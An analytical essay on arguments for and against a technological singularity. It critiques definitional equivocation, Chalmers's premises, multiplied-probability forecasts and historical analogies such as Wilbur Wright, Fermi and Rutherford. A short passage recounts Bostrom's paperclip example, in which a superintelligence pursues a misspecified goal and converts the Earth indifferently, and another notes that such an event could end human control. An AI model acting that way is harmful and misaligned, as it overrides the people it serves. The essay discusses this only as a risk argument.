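Eden (2016), who had co-edited a volume of essays on the singularity with replies to each by known critics, concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of the century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is ever faster growth in some quantity, such as computations per dollar. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, whether it lasts hours or decades. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond human ones that IQ scores no longer measure anything useful.

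This list is a good test for equivocation because someone can accept part of it and reject the rest. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but he denies the discontinuity. He argues that the step would be no more important on a cosmic scale than earlier increases in complexity. An event could be unremarkable on that scale and still end human control of the Earth, so part of this disagreement may also be about words. Eden's finding is a little weaker than it looks, since he decides which accounts count as careful. Good's intelligence explosion needs no acceleration before the first ultraintelligent machine, and it fits the formula only because Eden counts the later growth of machine intelligence as acceleration.

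Eden also found that "singularity" refers to two very different scenarios. In the first, software becomes superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the second, people merge with their technology and overcome disease and aging. Progress in AI is fairly direct evidence for the first scenario but much weaker evidence for the second, which also depends on biology. An advocate who points to better AI models and then promises an end to aging has switched from the first scenario to the second.

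Doubters equivocate as well. Transpolitica's chapter on denial mentions critics who argue that humanity has already survived several singularities, including speech, printing and the steam engine, so it will survive AI. This argument first uses "singularity" to mean any invention that changed the world, then to mean machines that surpass their makers, which steam engines did not do.

### Whether the word means anything

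Some skeptics think no definition of "singularity" is defensible. They present a trilemma in which the singularity is either a literal singularity, a metaphor or nonsense, and they argue that each option weakens the advocate's case.

The philosopher David Chalmers has described how intelligence could in theory become infinite, as a literal singularity requires (Chalmers 2010, *The Singularity*). Suppose a machine takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, the successor does the same in one year, and so on. The generations take 2 + 1 + ½ + … years, so infinitely many fit into four years. Doubters reply that such infinities occur in equations but probably never in nature, and Chalmers agrees that physics would stop the process. But an explosion of intelligence could still leave people far behind before it reached physical limits. The doubters'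 own comparison with water circling a drain illustrates this. A simple formula makes the water's speed a constant divided by its distance from the center, which gives an infinite speed at the center. Real water never moves infinitely fast, but it does speed up on the way in.

If "singularity" is a metaphor for some enormous transformation, doubters object that advocates support it with growth curves, and that the same data fit an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies only on a growth curve. (The philosopher David Thorstad has raised further objections to the growth assumptions.) But data that fit both curves equally well are no evidence for the S-curve either. It also matters where the curve levels off, because machine ability that followed an S-curve and flattened out at a thousand times the human level would still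 fulfill Good's prediction.

Some doubters say the word "singularity" is meaningless and recommend giving it up. They confuse having too many meanings with having none. Advocates would lose very little by giving up the word, because they could still claim that machines will greatly surpass people. Even someone who considers all talk of a singularity nonsense can consistently believe that claim.

### Chalmers's premises

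Chalmers himself showed how to state the argument without relying on the word. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
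3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.

Chalmers's argument concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and each statement carries the condition "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, complained that in a talk presenting the argument Chalmers refused to define his terms and hedged every premise against anything that might get in the way. The published paper answers both complaints. It defines the terms, and it limits defeaters to things that keep intelligent systems from using an ability they already have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to stop would be a defeater, but if building better minds turned out to be too hard, that would refute a premise. Without this limit, the objection to the hedging would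 be devastating, because a prediction that comes true "unless something prevents it" can't be wrong.

Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This is good evidence that AI is possible but weaker evidence about when it will arrive, because evolution had an immense amount of time and may have needed a great deal of luck. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, and in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. The premise is much easier to accept in 2026, but an advocate who cites the evolutionary argument for a date in the next few years is still claiming more than the argument supports.

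The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He pointed out that biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because improving the process does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software has the same limitation, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks far more likely to be extendible. But even if engineers can improve a system, it does not follow that they can easily improve it beyond the best human, because past improvement does not guarantee that further improvement will be easy.

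The argument depends most on its third premise, which requires what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains keep halving, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above the start. Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in ability let Turing design a computer while the average person designs nothing important. But this is a single striking case, and it is subject to selection bias because people remember Turing for what he designed.

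Chalmers also offered a version of the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. It requires some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a correlation between that ability and the ones people care about. He found the correlation more plausible for doing science than for being happy. Somebody also has to use the ability, and Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to, or would stop others from doing so. An advocate who drops "absent defeaters" from the conclusion therefore needs a separate argument that nobody will stop the process, and Chalmers did not claim to have one.

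His argument is valid, so the conclusion must be true if the premises are. But the conclusion can be unlikely even if each premise is likely. Suppose each of the three premises has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, and there is then a 70 percent chance that no defeater intervenes. The chance of AI++ by this route is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 36 percent.

### Multiplying the steps

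The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, used this kind of multiplication to work out which opinions are defensible. He let A be the arrival of human-level AI within a hundred years, B its rapid and repeated improvement of its own intelligence, and C the resulting transformation of the world. If C cannot happen without B, nor B without A, then

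p(C) = p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B)

For example, someone who puts the three factors at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 should give the singularity a probability of 0.21. Each step has at least an even chance, but the singularity is still improbable. An advocate who argues that each step is plausible and concludes that the outcome is likely has failed to multiply the probabilities.

Nielsen himself wanted to show that doubters cannot reasonably be certain. He thought that a reasonable person would give A and B probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 and C a probability from 0.2 to 0.9. Anything more extreme would require a deep understanding of intelligence that nobody had. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.2 percent, and multiplying the highest gives 73 percent. For people with more moderate views, he narrowed the range to about 1 to 50 percent.

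One reader objected that the method would assign a sizable probability to any claim people know little about, even a teacup in space. Nielsen replied that people know enough about spacecraft to be nearly certain that no teapot is orbiting Saturn. This is a fair answer about teapots, but it leaves open whether ignorance about AI justifies a middling estimate. A doubter could instead start from how rarely radical predictions come true. Another reader pointed out that human-level software might transform the world without becoming more intelligent, because people could copy it and run it faster. C can then happen without B, so the formula underestimates C's probability. If the transformation had a 10 percent chance of happening whenever a step in the chain failed, the 21 percent in the example would rise to about 29 percent.

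A third reader suggested adding a step between B and C, requiring that the machines also care about the physical world. Nielsen answered that this changes nothing, because the probabilities of the two smaller steps must multiply to the old p(C|B). The algebra is right, but the reader was worried about how people estimate probabilities. Someone who gives every step a probability between 0.2 and 0.9 will put the combined probability of two steps between 0.04 and 0.81, so the answer depends partly on how many steps the forecaster uses.

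### Too many steps and too many routes

Yudkowsky named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75 percent. Arbital concedes that the original 2 percent may have been reasonable. The mistake was more likely in Silver's estimates for the later stages, which he seems to have made without imagining how strong a candidate would have to be to reach them.

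To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose a project with six stages is equally likely to be easy, with a 90 percent chance of success at each stage, or hard, with a 30 percent chance at each. The average chance at each stage is 60 percent, and multiplying that across six stages gives just under 5 percent. The true probability of passing all six is about 27 percent, because an easy project does so 53 percent of the time and a hard one almost never does. After four successes, the project is almost certainly easy, and its chance of passing the fifth stage is about 89 percent.

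Doubters produced an unusually careful argument of this type for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated the chance that AI would be doing nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They split it into ten steps and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

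| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| AI that learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% |
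| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The contest's judges had put the probability between about 10 and 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they answered the two usual objections. They said they had kept the steps general enough to cover different routes to AGI and had adjusted the probabilities for success at earlier steps. For instance, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster but would also face more regulation and a greater risk of war.

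These precautions help, but the answer is still extremely sensitive to small errors in the same direction. Ten steps of about 58 percent each would give the same result as the actual estimates, while ten steps of 80 percent would give 11 percent. Yudkowsky, whom Arbital quotes, calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology", which goes too far. The probability that all ten steps happen can't be higher than the probability of any one of them, so if the 16 percent for running costs is right, the total can't exceed 16 percent, whatever the other nine estimates are. A reader who distrusts the product can therefore examine the lowest estimate on its own.

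Quoting the 0.4 percent against a singularity would also be a mistake. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose a very demanding target, and they wrote that even an expensive superhuman AGI would not meet it. Good's machines would not need robot bodies or low hourly rates to begin designing their successors. A doubter who moves from "AI will not do nearly all work cheaply by 2043" to "there will be no intelligence explosion" is equivocating.

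Advocates can make the opposite mistake, as the title of the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. Chalmers named several routes to AI, including brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning. Someone who gives each of four routes a 30 percent chance and treats them as independent will calculate a 76 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But one undiscovered obstacle might block them all. If the routes succeed or fail together, the chance is still 30 percent, however many are listed.

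### Answering the wrong argument

Eden accuses critics of attacking the plots of films. In *The Terminator* a malevolent computer sends robots to hunt people down, and in *The Matrix* machines farm human bodies for electricity. Almost all serious writers on the singularity reject such stories and describe a danger that comes from indifference. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, well-meaning programmers give a superintelligence the goal of making paperclips, and it starts turning the Earth into paperclip factories. Eden compares this with the sea mink, which hunters drove to extinction without intending to. Showing that machines would have no reason to hate people does not refute that argument. It also does not make superintelligence less likely, because how machines would behave is a separate question from whether anyone will build them.

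Eden cites articles in the *Guardian* and *Ars Technica* as examples, but these are too few to show how common the mistake is. Arguing against a film plot is reasonable when the other person believes it. The fallacy is to treat that argument as a refutation of writers who never held that view.

Other doubters reject the idea because of the faults of its over-enthusiastic advocates. Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*, another chapter by Wood, describes seven of these faults. Such advocates name precise dates, assume that the outcome must be good, hype particular methods or companies, play down the risks, use the word "singularity" in conflicting senses, oppose all regulation, and neglect more immediate problems. Wood calls it "a bad error of reasoning" to conclude from these faults that the whole subject can be ignored.

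He is right about the inference, because an advocate's dislike of regulation, for example, is no evidence about whether a singularity will happen. But the faults matter to a reader who cannot assess the arguments and has to take an advocate's word for them. An advocate who has announced an exact year without good grounds deserves less trust about the next claim. That is a reason to ignore the advocate's authority, but it does not weaken any argument the advocate gives. Similarly, advocates are wrong to dismiss all doubt just because some doubters have confused the singularity with *The Terminator*.

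### Assumptions about history

Even with consistent definitions and careful arithmetic, the two sides would still disagree about many of the numbers. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the dispute over whether AGI will transform society to three questions that they think science cannot settle by proof: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how long a stretch of history forecasters should use, and whether new ideas will overcome obstacles faster than obstacles accumulate. Growth accelerates if ideas overcome obstacles faster, stays steady if the two keep pace, and stagnates if obstacles accumulate faster.

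Some answers can be better supported than others, even without proof. Chalmers avoided most of the first question by judging intelligence only by behavior, since a machine that produces superintelligent results will change the world whether or not it understands anything. Measurements can make some answers to the last question more likely, even if they never settle it. The choice of time frame is the hardest to test. Some forecasters begin with the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI to the next ten years.

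Fisher and Severini conclude that advocates carry a heavy burden because they have to be right about all three questions. That is correct for anyone who calls the singularity inevitable, a position that Fisher and Severini say depends on a kind of faith and that other critics call fideism. The objection is less damaging to someone who calls the singularity likely. Fisher and Severini's list also includes continued exponential progress, which some arguments for an intelligence explosion do not need.

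Doubters who rely on S-curves can also make mistakes. Theodore Modis, a longstanding critic of Kurzweil, treats S-curves as the natural pattern of growth. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 percent of the population, but use in the United States has since passed 90 percent. Modis had warned that his forecast was only notional, and one miss does not discredit S-curves. It does show that assuming a ceiling is not enough to locate it, and a doubter who expects AI to level off below human ability must also locate the ceiling.

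Bostrom tried to avoid such assumptions by relying on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini suspect that the surveys reintroduced them through their respondents, about 68 percent of whom were recruited through conferences run by the surveys' creators. If those experts got their expectations from Vinge and Kurzweil, their agreement would add little to the original arguments. The suspicion is reasonable, but Fisher and Severini did not measure where the experts' opinions came from.

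Belief in a singularity may also affect whether one happens. Companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable have a strong incentive to build it first, and Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, this race will be a large part of the reason. Chalmers considered unwillingness and deliberate prevention the most likely obstacles to a singularity, but people who are convinced that nothing can stop one have little reason to try.

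## The comparison with flight and other doubted inventions

Advocates of the singularity often answer doubters by pointing to inventions that experts had dismissed. People had dreamed of flying for thousands of years, and experts called it impossible, but the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy in 1933, nine years before the first reactor ran. Advocates conclude that today's doubts about a singularity may turn out to be just as wrong.

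Such stories can support three arguments. An old dream can come true, so the long failure to build a thinking machine does not prove that nobody can. Experts can wrongly call a thing impossible, so they may be wrong about a singularity. And an invention can look decades away just before it arrives, so a singularity might be close even if it looks distant. One good example is enough to prove that each of these things can happen. But an advocate who wants to argue that a singularity is more probable has to show that they happen often, which one example can't do.

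The usual examples are remarks by Wilbur Wright, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Rutherford. All three expressed doubts, but their actual remarks were more reasonable than the popular versions.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

When Wilbur Wright accepted a medal from the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, he said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years". According to the version of the speech in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he added that the mistake had shocked him into giving up prediction. The remark is genuine in that Wright admitted to it, but he was recalling it seven years later, in a self-deprecating story told to an admiring audience.

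Wilbur Wright also left a different version in writing. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes his recollection that he had expected people to fly some day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". He was 34 in 1901, so this is close to the fifty years in his other version. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, and Time repeated it, which makes the mistake twenty times as large.

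The brothers were gloomy because their 1901 glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They went home that August thinking their experiments had failed, although the engineer Octave Chanute assured them that nobody had ever done better. The main fault turned out to be in the published tables of air pressure they had used to design the wings. *The Beginning of Human Flight* describes how they built a small wind tunnel, tested more than a hundred surfaces in it over the winter, and replaced the tables with their own measurements.

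Wilbur's pessimism may not even have lasted until the winter. In September 1901 he described the experiments to a meeting of engineers, in a talk published as *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. Chanute introduced him by explaining that inventors still had to solve stability before they could add a motor. According to *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur told the engineers that the age of flying machines would have arrived once people could balance and steer them. He would have given a very different impression of the prospects for flight in September than in August. The "fifty years" remark shows that a leading inventor can badly misjudge his own field in a bad month, but it is weak evidence of what he believed after thinking it over.

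### Fermi's ten percent

In a 2017 essay about the arrival of AGI, Yudkowsky wrote that in 1939, three years before building the first reactor, Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split further nuclei. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had estimated in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years away, but admitted he had lost the source.

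The figure of 90 percent goes back to the physicist Leo Szilard's *America 1938 through November 1940*, a set of recollections from the 1960s. Just after news reached the United States that uranium could split, Szilard asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to warn Fermi that a chain reaction might make bombs possible. Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When they went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium released neutrons and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if they might die of it.

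Yudkowsky's arithmetic is correct, but a ten percent chance is far from impossible. Someone who makes ten such estimates should expect one of the events to happen, so this one success does not show that Fermi was wrong to say ten percent. When he said it, nobody had measured whether splitting uranium released neutrons. Szilard and Walter Zinn did so on March 3, 1939, and found about two new neutrons for each one absorbed. Fermi confirmed the result with his own experiment.

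Even then the outcome was uncertain. Fermi later explained that a slightly greater or smaller probability could have made the difference between "possibility and impossibility". He and Szilard first tried a mixture of uranium and water, and thought they had shown it would work until a visitor, George Placzek, found their mistake. In July, Szilard realized that graphite was much more likely to work. An intelligence explosion depends on a similar number, the *r* from the comparison with a chain reaction, but advocates have no measurement of *r* as clean as the one Szilard and Zinn made in an afternoon.

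*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, draws a stronger lesson from the same conversation. It concludes that even a renowned expert's first intuition is often a bad guide to drastic change, and asks what physical argument Fermi had for "Nuts!" The question is fair, because Szilard thought it obvious that the fragments of a uranium nucleus would emit neutrons, since they were too heavy for their electric charge. Fermi's ten percent may well have been too low. The website also claims that Fermi wanted to publish the idea and lost that argument. But Szilard recalled that he had wanted to keep the neutron measurements secret, and that the head of Columbia's physics department eventually decided to publish everything, as Fermi had urged.

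Szilard's own behavior is better evidence that an invention can look distant shortly before it arrives. He thought of a chain reaction in 1933 and spent years looking for an element that could sustain one. He had believed in chain reactions longer than anyone, but he gave up when his last hope, indium, turned out to behave ordinarily. On December 21, 1938, four years before the first reactor ran, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent application. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered the splitting of uranium that same month. Szilard heard about it in January and canceled the withdrawal by telegram.

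### Rutherford's moonshine

In the most dramatic version of the nuclear story, Rutherford declared nuclear energy impossible, and within twenty-four hours Szilard had worked out how to release it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used this story to argue against confidence that human-level AI is impossible or far away. As Human Journey's *Human Compatible* summarizes his view, sudden breakthroughs are unpredictable, and betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy when the future is at stake.

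In a speech in Leicester on September 11, 1933, Rutherford warned against looking for power in the transmutation of atoms because such expectations were "the merest moonshine", according to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933) in the journal *Nature*. In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times reported the news in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) under the words "A theory exploded".

The London *Times* printed a fuller version, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. He granted that a single collision could release far more energy than the proton brought with it, but said, correctly, that "on the average" the method would not yield energy. *Advent calendar #23* compares the method to powering an engine with antimatter made in a particle accelerator. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Rutherford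 also limited his verdict to the means and knowledge available at the time, and Rabi, Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein were among those who agreed with him. In the same talk, Rutherford called the neutron a very powerful tool for future research.

Rutherford may not have been sincere. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release atomic energy and publicly dismissed the idea because he feared it could lead to a weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes his fear that people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the remark is a poor example of an expert's blindness, but a reason to distrust what experts say publicly about dangerous technologies, whether they call them feasible or not.

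The twenty-four-hour interval is also doubtful. The historian Richard Rhodes, in *Moonshine*, places Szilard's idea at a London street crossing on September 12, the day after the lecture. But the BBC's *A Point of View* places it in early October, and in *England 1933* Szilard wrote only that he had been pondering Rutherford's statement in the fall of 1933. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* describes him as coming from the lecture, though Rutherford had given it in Leicester the day before.

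The exact date of Szilard's idea for a chain reaction matters less than the fact that he had no element that could sustain one, and five years later he still had none. Wattenberg (1993) points out in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* that the first reactor ran nine years after Rutherford's remark. An advocate who says it took one day is counting the time to Szilard's idea, not to a working reactor. Nine years is still a short time for a technology that eminent physicists had dismissed, so the case does support the argument that experts can be wrong.

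### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky used the stories of Wright and Fermi to argue that not knowing how to build something feels much the same whether the invention is two years off or fifty. He made the same inference in his reply to Aaronson. An expert who calls an invention distant therefore gives almost no information about its date, because the likelihood ratio of the statement is close to 1. Yudkowsky did not infer that AGI was near, and he noted that people had also called flight fifty years away when it really was fifty years away.

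He also argued that the date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, so an expert with average knowledge may be years behind without realizing it. Experts also tend, he said, to judge how hard a problem is with their present tools, although future tools will be better. At one conference, he asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that they were sure nobody could do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future did not come from any model of how the field was progressing.

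Yudkowsky therefore predicted that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, so people obey alarms mainly because they make leaving socially acceptable. He expected every sign of approaching AGI to remain open to argument, so that anyone who reacted would risk looking foolish.

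AI executives' announcements in 2026 fit that prediction, since other people promptly disputed them. But people would also dispute the signs if no singularity were coming. The continuing argument therefore supports Yudkowsky's view of how people react to signs, but it doesn't support the claim that a singularity is close.

The history of flight shows the limits of his argument about expert forecasts. In 1809 the engineer George Cayley was "perfectly confident" that people would soon travel by air. Suppose a skeptic had predicted at the end of that year, and of every year through 1902, that nobody would fly a powered airplane within the next five years. Of those 94 forecasts, the 89 made up to 1897 would have been right and the 5 made from 1898 on would have been wrong. The skeptic would have been right about 95 percent of the time but given no warning of the first flight, because the forecast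 was the same in 1850 as in 1900.

Yudkowsky is right that a forecast like this cannot help anyone tell whether an invention is close. But disregarding it leaves people with the odds they started from and does not make an early date more likely. For most of the nineteenth century, a prediction that the airplane would not arrive within five years was very likely to be right.

It is less clear that the people closest to an invention usually fail to foresee it. Chanute and Wilbur Wright could name the main remaining problem two years before the first powered flight, and Szilard believed in July 1939 that nuclear energy on an industrial scale was at hand. Yudkowsky answers that outsiders could not have told these people apart from the enthusiasts who had been promising success for decades, which seems plausible. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Scientific American did not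 declare until May 1908, more than four years after the Wrights' first powered flight, that there could be "no further doubt" about their ability to fly. But this is evidence that outsiders are slow to notice, a weaker claim than that even the inventors are taken by surprise. Deciding between the two claims would require forecasts about many inventions, including ones that never arrived.

### Dreams that failed and stories that survive

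In 2008, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued against the singularity by listing imagined technologies that had not arrived. Perone's *The same old historicism, now on AI* quotes his argument that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. Pinker's examples were domed cities, jet-pack commuting, underwater cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, all of which he had heard about as a child. He concluded that there was "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity.

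His general point about imagination is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from the list. He chose those five dreams because they had failed, and advocates who cite flight also choose their example by its outcome. Most of the five failed because too few people wanted them at their price. That may not apply to AI, since companies already spend enormous sums on it. Engineers could probably build a domed city, for example, so the list is better evidence that a technology can be possible and still never spread.

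Attempts to build a perpetual motion machine have all failed. A machine that produces more energy than it uses would violate the conservation of energy, so experts who call it impossible can cite a well-tested law, whereas doubters of a singularity have no comparable law to cite.

Alchemy is harder to classify because its goal turned out to be possible, but reaching it made nobody rich. People tried for centuries to turn cheap metals into gold, and chemists eventually concluded that it could not be done. Then physicists learned to change one element into another. A 1932 newspaper report, *Lord Rutherford's Work*, announced that the splitting of atoms had brought the alchemist's dream "within the reach of technical possibility", while Rutherford insisted that the experiments had no immediate commercial value. The same report wrongly claimed that the experimenters had disproved the law of conservation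 of energy, when the extra energy actually came from the mass of the nuclei.

A table with two rows and two columns shows what all these examples leave out:

| | It happened | It has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| **People widely doubted it** | Airplanes, nuclear power | Perpetual motion |
| **People widely expected it** | Faster computers, longer bridges | Jet-pack commuting, nuclear-powered cars |

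The sorting is rough, because opinions differed at the time and changed over the years, but advocates' famous stories all belong in the top left cell. The base rate, the share of doubted inventions that succeeded, is the number of cases in that cell divided by the number in the whole top row. An advocate could tell the same five success stories if there were also five failures, which would make the base rate 50 percent, or 495 failures, which would make it 1 percent.

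Collections of failed predictions make the problem worse. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* includes Wilbur Wright's prediction that human flight was fifty years away and a remark attributed to the physicist Lord Kelvin that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. Such lists leave out every skeptic who was right, so their length doesn't show how often skeptics are wrong. The Galileo gambit depends on the same omission.

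Arthur C. Clarke turned such cases into a rule, often called his First Law, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) half-jokingly applies to Russell. It holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, but one who calls it impossible "is very probably wrong". Kelvin fits the rule well. In 1907, when he was in his eighties, he read Rutherford's book on radioactivity and still refused to believe that one element could turn into another. But every elderly physicist who has rejected perpetual motion is a counterexample, and these cases are mostly forgotten. Clarke's rule may be true of scientists who call something impossible when their theories don't rule it out. Showing that it holds for elderly scientists in general would require counting how often they were right and wrong, and Clarke did not provide such a count.

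### Birds and brains

The comparison with flight has real force in one respect, because animals could already fly. According to Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur Wright recalled in a legal deposition that people had treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility". The brothers thought it was possible because so many different kinds of animals did it. In an account published by American Heritage, Orville said that after reading a book on ornithology in 1899, they could see nothing in a bird that people could not build on a larger scale.

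Birds are heavier than air and they fly, so no law of nature forbids heavier-than-air flight. This makes them an existence proof, a single example that refutes a claim of impossibility. Brains are an existence proof for AI. A brain is a physical object that thinks, so matter can think. Someone who believes that thought requires an immaterial soul will reject this premise, but anyone who accepts it has to give up the claim that a thinking machine is impossible in principle. This is a much better argument than citing skeptics' past mistakes, because it doesn't depend on how often skeptics are wrong.

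But an existence proof only covers cases like the example. Doubling all of a bird's dimensions multiplies its wing area by four and its weight by eight, so each square inch of wing has to carry twice as much. Birds therefore did not prove that a machine large enough to carry a person could fly. Likewise, brains prove that human-level intelligence is possible, but not that much greater intelligence is, still less that machines can design better machines in a runaway process. The mathematical results of 2026 show that machines can do research, but there is still no example of such a process.

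An existence proof also doesn't show when people will build something. Great Aviation Quotes includes a passage from about 1505 in which Leonardo da Vinci called a bird an instrument that works by mathematical law and argued that people could reproduce it. He was right, but it took almost four hundred years. Birds were the same in the Wrights' day as in his, but by then there were light engines, reliable measurements of lift and a method of steering.

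On October 9, 1903, sixty-nine days before the Wright brothers flew, a *New York Times* editorial used the evolution of birds to estimate how long it would take to develop a flying machine. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had just failed to launch one. According to IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*, the writer supposed that nature might need a thousand years to make an easy flier out of a bird with rudimentary wings, or ten thousand for one with no wings. The writer concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might need from one million to ten million years.

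The editorial writer assumed that engineers would be slower than evolution, the reverse of Chalmers's assumption about AI. The history of the airplane favors Chalmers's assumption, but "faster than evolution" could mean anything from a decade to many thousands of years. Promising early progress doesn't show when the work will be finished either, and treating it as proof that success is near is called the first-step fallacy.

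### People once feared coffee

Doubters of AI risk use the same kind of argument in reverse. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that people keep telling him worries about AI will come to nothing because some past worry did. They usually cite overpopulation or global cooling, but the example that prompted his post was an old fear of coffee. Alexander compared this to reasoning that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut is a fish, AI must also be a fish. The coffee argument is about whether AI is dangerous, not whether a singularity will happen, but Pinker's argument from jet packs has the same form.

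Alexander then asked whether he had ever been equally foolish, and remembered Russell's story about Rutherford, which he had liked as a warning against certainty. But the argument that "people were wrong to call nuclear reactions impossible, so they may be wrong about superintelligent AI" seemed uncomfortably similar to the one about coffee, and he considered several ways to defend both.

One defense is that the Rutherford story is an existence proof that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, so people should be less certain now. Alexander thought this achieves very little. Naming a lottery winner gives other people no reason to be less confident that their own tickets will lose. A single counterexample refutes only a claim of absolute certainty, which few people make. His objection holds for the Rutherford and coffee examples, which have no physical connection with AI. Birds and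 brains are different, because they are examples of what skeptics called impossible, namely heavy objects that fly and matter that thinks.

Another defense is that the example reminds people of a general pattern. Hearing about Rutherford may remind them of the experts who dismissed airplanes, and hearing about coffee may remind them of the panics over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander answered that people can just as easily recall examples of the opposite pattern. People worried too little about tobacco and leaded gasoline, and experts who called perpetual motion impossible were correct. The defense works only if someone shows that one pattern is more common than the other, which would mean filling in the rest of the table. Alexander suspected that this was somewhere between never done and impossible in principle. "Impossible in principle" seems too pessimistic, since researchers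 can choose a set of old forecasts and check how they turned out.

Alexander's last suggestion was that the example might be one small piece of evidence among many. Someone arguing that Russia will win its war with Ukraine might mention that Russia has good tanks, which proves nothing alone but could be part of a longer argument. He decided that the value of such a fact depends on how the speaker found it. If the speaker was looking for Russian advantages, the audience learns only that Russia has at least one, which they could have guessed. The fact is worth slightly more if the speaker picked an aspect of the war at random.

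Suppose, for illustration, that skeptics of new inventions are right either 50 or 90 percent of the time. If an invention is chosen at random and the skeptics turn out to have been wrong about it, the likelihood ratio is 50/10, or 5, in favor of the lower figure. But if an advocate searches through fifty inventions for one such case, the search will almost always succeed at the lower figure and will succeed 99.5 percent of the time at the higher one, so the likelihood ratio of the advocate's example is only about 1.005.

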